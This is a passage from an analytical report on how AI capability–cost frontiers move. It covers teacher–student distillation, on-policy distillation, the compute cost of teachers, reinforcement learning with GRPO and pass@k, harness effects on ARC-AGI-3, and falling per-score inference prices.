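Here H(a, b) = −Σ a_i log b_i is the cross-entropy, which for a given a is smallest when b equals a. The first term compares the student's ordinary probabilities q with the correct label y. The second compares the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature T, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The factor T² compensates for the second term's gradients, which shrink in proportion to 1/T². Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with little weight on the correct label.

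Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors, and a smaller one, the student, made 146. When the student also had to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made only 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student got 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test wrong, mostly because of a general bias against answering "3". After they corrected this bias, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s, though it had learned about them only from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

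For a language model, the labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. Training a student on these probabilities requires access to them and normally a vocabulary shared by both models.

### Written answers and graded attempts

A developer can also have the teacher write answers to many questions and fine-tune the student on them as ordinary text. This works even if the teacher's owner keeps the model's output probabilities secret. But the student trains only on the teacher's solutions. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it faces a situation its training did not cover, and further errors tend to follow.

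On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts instead. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token of that answer. Each token receives the reward

r = log p_teacher − log p_student

If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.05, the reward is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to produce that token in the same context.

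Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up by an American AI company, shows how this works on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it followed from the text before it. Reinforcement learning typically gives the whole attempt one reward based on its final answer, so it cannot locate such a mistake.

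Alibaba combined these methods for its smaller Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the students first trained on the teachers' written answers and then on their own attempts, with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. Thinking Machines quotes the results for one student on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The student scored 55.0% after training on written answers. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

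### Counting the teacher's cost

The 1,800 hours presumably exclude training the teacher. Leaving this out can greatly change the estimated gain. In a hypothetical case, training a teacher takes 10²⁵ FLOP, training a student directly takes 10²⁴, and distilling a student with the same score takes 10²³. The compute-equivalent gain is tenfold if the teacher's compute is not counted. If that compute is divided among the teacher's students, the gain depends on how many there are.

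| Number of students | Total cost, trained directly (FLOP) | Total cost, teacher and distilled students (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.12 × 10²⁵ | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 |

With a single student, distillation takes about ten times as much compute as direct training. Each distilled student saves 9 × 10²³ FLOP, so it takes 12 students for the savings to exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP used for the teacher.

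The teacher also uses compute during distillation. Training the student takes about six operations per parameter per token, and computing the teacher's probabilities takes about two. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters, computing its probabilities takes about 3.3 times (20/6) as many operations as training the student. In the example, each distilled student would then take 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²³. The gain with an already trained teacher falls from 10 to 2.3, and the break-even point rises from 12 students to 18. A developer can avoid some of this extra compute by storing and reusing the teacher's outputs.

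Thinking Machines' own experiment shows that the compute saved by on-policy distillation depends on how the teacher's work is counted. The method raised an 8-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 using 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about half of it for the teacher. By extrapolation, getting the same improvement by training on the teacher's written answers would take 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the student, plus 3.4 × 10²¹ for the teacher to write them. On-policy distillation therefore needs about a ninth as much compute if the answers already exist, and about a thirtieth as much if the teacher still has to write them. Neither comparison includes the compute used to train the teacher.

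In practice, the teacher is often free to whoever trains the student. A company that sells access to its largest model would have trained it anyway, and an outside developer can download an open-weight teacher that someone else paid to train. But a chart that plots each model's score against its own training compute would show the student in the example as a tenfold algorithmic advance, even if distillation had only shifted compute from the student's training to the teacher's.

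### When distillation beats direct training

The invented example assumes that distillation needs a tenth of the compute. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how the saving depends on the student, the teacher and the budget. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, using up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. In the usual approximation, the total cost of producing one student is

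C = 6 · N_S · D_S + 2 · N_T · D_S + 6 · N_T · D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are their training tokens. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's work during distillation, and the third is the teacher's own training. Busbridge and colleagues used a more exact count of operations and compared four cases, which include or leave out the second and third terms.

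If the third term counts and there is only one student, direct training always gives a lower loss. Busbridge and colleagues remark that this is expected, since otherwise distillation would minimize the loss better than minimizing it directly.

If the teacher already exists, distillation works better than direct training up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. Beyond that budget, direct training catches up, because a model given enough text can learn everything its size allows, while a distilled student usually remains limited by its teacher. The compute-equivalent gain from distillation therefore depends on scale, and for a student of fixed size it eventually disappears as the budget grows.

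In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, students improved as the teacher's loss fell, up to a point, and then got worse. They call this the capacity gap and attribute it to the difference in learning ability between the two models. When all compute is counted, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. At larger budgets, it is better to train that teacher for longer than to use a larger one, which would need more compute to run on every token.

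These results concern loss on web text, which is plentiful. Worked solutions to hard mathematics problems are much scarcer, so training directly on human text is probably a weaker alternative to distillation there, and reinforcement learning is the more relevant one.

### The cheap end of the frontier

Distillation lowers the cost of abilities that some model already has. In the invented frontier at the beginning of the report, system A cost $1 and scored 50, while D cost $6 and scored 75. A student model distilled from D that cost $1 and scored 60 would dominate A and raise the low-cost end of the frontier, but the highest score would still be 75 and would still cost $6.

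The best-known example is a group of student models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The table shows four of the six alongside R1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. MATH-500 is a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

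| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
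| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

On all four tests, the 32-billion-parameter student beats the model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, with a lead of 25.6 points on AIME. Both models have the same inference cost per token, so the student is a clear gain for anyone who doesn't have to pay for R1.

The larger students do little to move the frontier if it is measured in operations per token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture of experts, uses only about 37 billion for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student therefore saves little computation and scores lower on every test, and the 70-billion-parameter student does more computation than R1. Both models' main advantage is that they need much less memory. The 7- and 1.5-billion-parameter students need far less computation and memory than R1.

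The smallest student's score was 86% of R1's on MATH-500 but only 26% of R1's on LiveCodeBench. It scored higher than GPT-4o on both mathematics tests and lower on the other two. An easy test can therefore make a student look close to its teacher when it is far behind on harder tests.

Distillation may also explain much of the fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main cause, because each better frontier model can be used to train better small ones. This is plausible, but the post doesn't test it.

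### Can a student exceed its teacher?

A student can outperform its teacher if it has abilities of its own. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026), Bao, Li and colleagues tested all 25 teacher–student pairings of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model served as a teacher after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and as a student without it. Whenever the student was larger than its teacher, its best score was higher than the teacher's.

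The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher, which could solve no more than about 41% of the test problems itself, so much of the student's ability must have come from its earlier training. With a teacher of its own size, the student reached 87.3%, within half a point of what reinforcement learning achieved directly. Using a small teacher avoids the expense of reinforcement learning on the large model, but the student scored about ten points lower.

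Bao and colleagues fitted a formula to the share of problems that the student still gets wrong at its best:

1 − G = 0.97 · N_S^(−0.30) · N_T^(0.27) · (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

G and G_T are the scores of the student and the teacher, and N_S and N_T are their sizes in billions of parameters. The formula treats a teacher larger than the student as the same size as the student, because extra size beyond that point brought no reliable benefit. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored lower with the largest teacher (37.7%) than with the 3-billion-parameter one (40.8%). The positive exponent on N_T means that the smaller of two teachers with the same score is better. Doubling the student's size removes about 19% of its errors if the teacher stays the same and is smaller than the student. These results all come from single runs on one family of models and one kind of task.

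Weak teachers can also help during pretraining. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens, paired with 24 teachers. Even a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 1.3% relative to ordinary training, although the student became slightly worse at predicting text. A teacher identical to the student except for its random seed improved all the averages. The strongest teacher raised benchmark accuracy by 2.8%, less than the 4.3% gain from a teacher of the student's size trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

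In rarer cases a student beats a much larger teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with a modified form of on-policy distillation overtook its 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 64.5%, on a set of logic puzzles about who is lying. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student's performance collapsed midway through training and stayed below the teacher's after it recovered. These results cover only one type of puzzle, so they are little evidence about general ability.

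A student can beat its teacher without beating the best existing model. To raise the top of the frontier, distillation would have to improve the best model itself, which self-distillation might do. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which one version of a model is given extra information, such as a worked solution or the error message from a failed test, and grades another version's attempts. The second version learns to do as well without that information. In an early experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), students surpassed a teacher of the same size that scored 20.5% on primary-school mathematics problems. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists Composer 2.5, from the software company Cursor, among the recent models trained with self-distillation.

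A developer might also try to pass an ability up through a family of models by having each student teach a larger one. Bao and colleagues tried this, and the final model in every chain scored lower than one taught directly by the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers scored higher than the smallest. DeepSeek-R1's developers likewise expect that progress beyond existing limits may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. There is therefore strong evidence that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper, but little evidence that it improves the best available capabilities.

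### What students lose

Early student models often copied the teacher's style but not its competence. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied open models fine-tuned on the outputs of commercial ones. The students improved in style and instruction following, but not in factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these shortcomings.

Distillation from reasoning models has overturned this finding for mathematics and programming, as the DeepSeek students show, but factual knowledge is still a weak point. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tested DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on medical codes, patent classes and general facts. The student did worse than a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, and in several cases worse than the ordinary Qwen model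 without reasoning training. It would write "Wait" as if reconsidering, but then keep its first answer or give another wrong one.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared four of DeepSeek's distilled models with ordinary chat models of the same sizes and found that the distilled models hallucinated considerably more often on three benchmarks. But the chat models had different post-training, so distillation may not be the only cause.

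One explanation is that students mainly learn how to set out a line of reasoning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on solutions that reached wrong answers. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 21.5 points on the problems it had seen solved wrongly, compared with 23.3 points when the solutions were correct. Wrong solutions can still contain many correct steps, so the students may have learned some mathematics from them too. But if the benefit depends so little on whether the answers are right, it makes sense that facts transfer poorly.

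Some students also lose abilities during distillation. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined problems that students solved before distillation but failed afterwards. Some students became overconfident about facts they hadn't learned, and others got stuck repeating themselves. Others reached the right intermediate answer, then rechecked it unnecessarily and changed it to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer in 89 to 95% of cases. The analysis covers only failures, so it does not show how common such failures are.

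Distillation can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning less accurate. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports this result for a model tested on medical questions. Distillation raised the error rate by about 16 to 20 percentage points for most kinds of reasoning steps, and by more for steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis. The reasoning contained more errors even on questions the model answered correctly both before and after distillation. A benchmark that checks only answers would show an improvement, but the errors matter to a doctor who reads the explanation.

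The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is less consistent. *ReJump* (2025) suggests that a distilled model with 14 billion parameters may do worse than its base model on MATH-500 but better on an arithmetic puzzle that rewards trying many combinations. The MATH-500 result is hard to reconcile with the 93.9% that DeepSeek reports for its student of that size. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how closely models follow human patterns of difficulty. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1 and 0.53 for the base models, but only 0.34 for the distilled models. This suggests that distillation did not pass on R1's closer match to human difficulty, though a low correlation does not in itself mean lower accuracy.

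### Comparing at equal inference cost

A student model gives up some of its teacher's capability in exchange for a lower running cost, so dominance should be judged against another model that costs the same to run. The losses in factual knowledge persist in that comparison, since the tests compared students with ordinary models of the same size. The losses may be larger than measured, because students usually write more tokens per answer and so cost more per question.

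The extra tokens can cancel much of a small model's advantage. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o generated 711. If the 1.5-billion-parameter student generated as many tokens as R1, it would need about 2.6 × 10¹³ operations per problem. A model with about 19 billion parameters could generate 711 tokens with the same number of operations. That model would probably beat the student on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, but perhaps not on AIME, where even GPT-4o scored only 9.3%.

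Distillation during pretraining has a better record at equal inference cost, because it doesn't train the student to write longer answers. Lu and Liu compared their distilled students with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. The best teachers reduced perplexity by 4.3% on text like the training data and by 8.9% on average across 11 other collections, which included code, legal judgments and medical questions. Benchmark accuracy also rose with most teachers. Lu and Liu chose the best mixture of teacher and text separately for each kind of measure, so a single student might not achieve all these gains. The equal training budgets also left out the compute for the teachers.

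## Does training models to reason shift the frontier or extend it?

Distillation passes on reasoning ability that a teacher model already has. Developers create that ability mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program compares each final answer with the known solution or, for programming tasks, runs the code against tests. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

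GRPO, a widely used version of the method, scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can reason at any length before giving one. On hard problems, attempts that check intermediate results or try a second approach presumably succeed more often, and training reinforces these behaviors. The trained model can therefore benefit from much longer reasoning.

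### From points to curves

The invented systems at the beginning of the report each had one price and one score, but a reasoning model has a curve of prices and scores because its user can choose how long it reasons. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, plots each reasoning model as a series of connected points, one for each reasoning level. The curves typically flatten as reasoning time grows.

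The frontier is still the outer edge, or envelope, of all the curves. If s_i(c) is the score of model i when it spends c per task, then

F(c) = max_i s_i(c)

A new model shifts the frontier if it scores higher at every level of spending, and extends the frontier if it scores higher only at higher levels of spending. In the table, which uses invented numbers, model S shifts the frontier and model X extends it.

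| Spending per task | Old model | Model S | Model X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 40 | 48 | 38 |
| 10 cents | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| $1 | 55 | 63 | 65 |
| $10 | 56 | 64 | 76 |

The curve for S has the same shape as the old model's and lies above it everywhere. The curve for X starts below the old model's, meets it at 10 cents per task and keeps rising after the old one has flattened. Replacing the old model with X therefore gains nothing at 10 cents per task but gains 20 points at $10, an improvement that no amount of spending on the old model would have achieved. The frontier across all three models follows S at low budgets and X at high ones.

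### A tenfold gain in training compute

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The index does not account for cost.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), in an analysis for Epoch AI, fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from moving to reasoning models. For o1 compared with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, the gain was about 9-fold on GPQA-Diamond. Their estimates across benchmarks and pairs of models were mostly between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

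Running costs rose much more. Ho and Berg also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. The newer model generated 2 to 3 times as many tokens, and switching on its "extended thinking" multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

These figures suggest that the gain in training compute did not make answers cheaper. By the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 (√10) times as many parameters, so each token costs about 3.2 times as much. The reasoning model reaches the same score by writing at least ten times as many tokens. If the larger model existed, it would probably be cheaper per answer, and reasoning would mainly save the expense of training it. The comparison is rough, and Ho and Berg note that there may not be enough text to train a model many orders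 of magnitude larger than today's.

The gains were also uneven across tasks. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, while most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models did little better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg warn that benchmarks tend to use tasks with easily checked answers, which suit reasoning training best.

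### How much of the gain comes from spending more?

Ho and Berg attributed roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. The philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed the same two Claude models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He pointed out that even with extended thinking off, the newer model produced about twice as much text as the older one, so part of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Ord fitted a line to the newer model's scores at different output lengths and used it to estimate its score at the older model's length.

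| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The gains in the first column shift the frontier, and those in the second extend it. On MATH level 5, the full gain takes up to 30 times as many tokens. The score rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor.

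The small shift is less certain than the larger gain, because Ord had to extend the fitted line to shorter answers than the newer model wrote. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. The larger gain depends on spending, but it also came from training. Ord writes that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long reasoning productively, which the older model could not do however much was spent.

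Spending may also be higher because models are being used for larger tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that a model's costs should be compared with what a person would charge for the same task. A person charges about ten times as much for a ten-hour job as for a one-hour job. If a model costs $1 to run on the short job and $10 on the long one, its cost as a share of the human cost is the same. By this standard, spending is a problem only when that share rises. A newer model that completes longer tasks at the same low share has shifted the frontier, even though each task costs more.

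Most of the gains over 2025 may have been shifts in this sense, but the case for that rests on judgement and illustrative curves, and the available measurements are not enough to settle the question. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has data on cost and task length, but the curves drawn from these data show what agents had achieved when they were cut off early. An agent working to a small budget from the start might do better.

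Epoch AI accepts that new abilities often need long outputs at first, but argues that the cost soon falls. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI's very rough estimate is that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year, though this may be too high because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses. If the trend is real, an ability that first extends the frontier at its expensive end can become affordable within a year or two.

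Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning makes poor use of extra training compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much reasoning raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He inferred that training would need about 10,000 times the compute to match what 100 times the reasoning achieves. Epoch AI considers this estimate weak because it relies on a few points from charts without numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change how fast performance improves with training compute. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer training recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO.

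### When the base model overtakes the trained one

A user can also spend more by letting a model try the same problem many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then

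pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all problems

Training can make a model better on a single attempt but worse over many. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 16% and the trained model 45%. The base model moves ahead at seven attempts, and with 256 it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model cannot exceed 50%.

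Yue and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all their comparisons. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as GRPO training proceeds. Omni-MATH is a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
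| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 training steps, when the score with 256 attempts had fallen only slightly. Over the next 300 steps, the Omni-MATH score rose 3.2 points with one attempt and fell 4.4 points with 256.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems models solved before and after training. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, another trained model failed on four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model could not. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest primary-school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, which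 suggests the model was not just guessing.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions easier to find but adds no new ones. Their results mostly support this, though less uniformly than they suggest. After 150 training steps, the trained model still beat the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, and three of the six algorithms they compared slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts. Distillation had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if R1 supplied solutions that Qwen could not have found.

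In practice, many attempts help only if someone can recognize the correct one. A programmer with a good set of tests can, but a user asking a factual question usually can't. That user would be much better off with the trained model. The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of cost. If the trained model writes longer answers, the base model gets more attempts for the same money, so the curves cross at a lower budget than they would if both models' attempts cost the same.

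### Can training keep the rare solutions?

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, suggests that the loss occurs because rare solutions can disappear before training rewards them. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no correct one about 92% of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to the GRPO update. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's answers less varied.

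Zhou tested a remedy that trains the model normally on problems the base model solved at least once in eight attempts, and keeps it close to its original behaviour on the rest. In three training runs, this did better than ordinary GRPO whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 256.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, recommend almost the opposite allocation. They argue that a problem solved once in eight attempts is already nearly certain to be solved within 256 attempts, so further training on it cannot improve that result but can still make the model's answers less varied. Their method concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves and skips those it solves often. When all attempts at a problem fail, it makes those wrong attempts less likely, whereas GRPO does nothing. The table compares this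 selective training with GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark and model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500, selective | 75.6 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
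| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, selective | 9.9 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 46.8 | 63.3 |

GRPO falls behind the base model somewhere between 4 and 16 attempts, while selective training stays ahead throughout. On these two benchmarks, selective training therefore shifts the base model's curve instead of crossing it, though it scores slightly lower than GRPO on one attempt. The 10-point lead on AIME at 256 attempts is only three problems.

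Stopping training earlier also helps. On two other mathematics benchmarks, continuing from 5 to 20 passes over the training data raised the average single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered the score with 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Part of the gain could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

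Other papers, including ProRL (2025), reply that longer and more carefully controlled training does lead to new solutions. Length alone is evidently not enough, because the models trained by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues did worse as training went on when they were allowed many attempts at each problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus between the two positions, which is that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond the model's reach.

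A little outside help seems to let models solve such problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models on mathematics in three rounds. In each round, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then applied GRPO. The average score with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, so the gain cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

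These experiments used short, self-contained problems and models with at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues suggest that training on tasks with many steps and feedback from an environment might produce abilities that the base model lacks. Epoch AI believes that this has already happened, and that earlier models could not have done many of METR's longer tasks with any amount of computation at run time.

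### The software around the model

A model's curve also depends on its harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and goals by experimenting. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for all developers' models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost of the run at each level of reasoning effort.

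| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Every run with the adapter scored higher and cost less than every run with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

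The usual relation between spending and score also reversed. With the adapter, each level of effort cost less than the one below it, and with the standard harness, maximum effort was both the cheapest setting and the best. Presumably a model that reasons more about each move wastes fewer moves.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history instead raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

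These gains are large, but much of the difference may come from removing a handicap. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and already uses both settings in its own products, so customers of those products would not have seen the frontier move. ARC Prize compares models on the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which The Next Web warns against.

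ARC Prize does not give a cost per game for Astra, but its earlier announcement, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, says the test set contained 55 games. Astra's best runs therefore cost about $475 per game with the standard harness and $340 with the adapter. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so even with the adapter Astra cost about 19 times as much as a person who finished the game. On the first ARC-AGI benchmark, an early version of OpenAI's o3 cost about 5 times as much as a person, at $27 per task compared with roughly $5, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The tasks are too different for the two ratios to show a trend, but Astra's near-perfect score is clearly at the expensive end of the frontier.

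## Has the measured frontier moved at every level and for every kind of task?

Prices, the main public record for testing whether the whole frontier has moved evenly, have fallen at nearly every level that researchers have tracked, but at very different rates. If better algorithms moved the whole frontier by the same factor, low and high scores would get cheaper at the same rate, whether the task was a chess puzzle or a mathematics problem.

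### The cheapest route to a score

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate the lowest cost at which any available model could reach a given score at each point since 2023. They count both the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each token. They also consider different reasoning settings and token budgets, which cap how much a model may write. Varying the budget gives each model a curve of costs and scores.

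This lowest cost fell by about 47% a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ leaves about 8% of the original cost).

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that an o3 model OpenAI released in January 2025 reached 75% on GPQA-Diamond, after a correction for guessing, at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less. The cost fell roughly 80-fold a year, so this example is far from typical. OpenAI cut Luna's price in July 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the new rate as $1.20 per million output tokens. Even at that rate, 0.04 cents pays for only about 330 tokens, so Luna presumably wrote very little reasoning.

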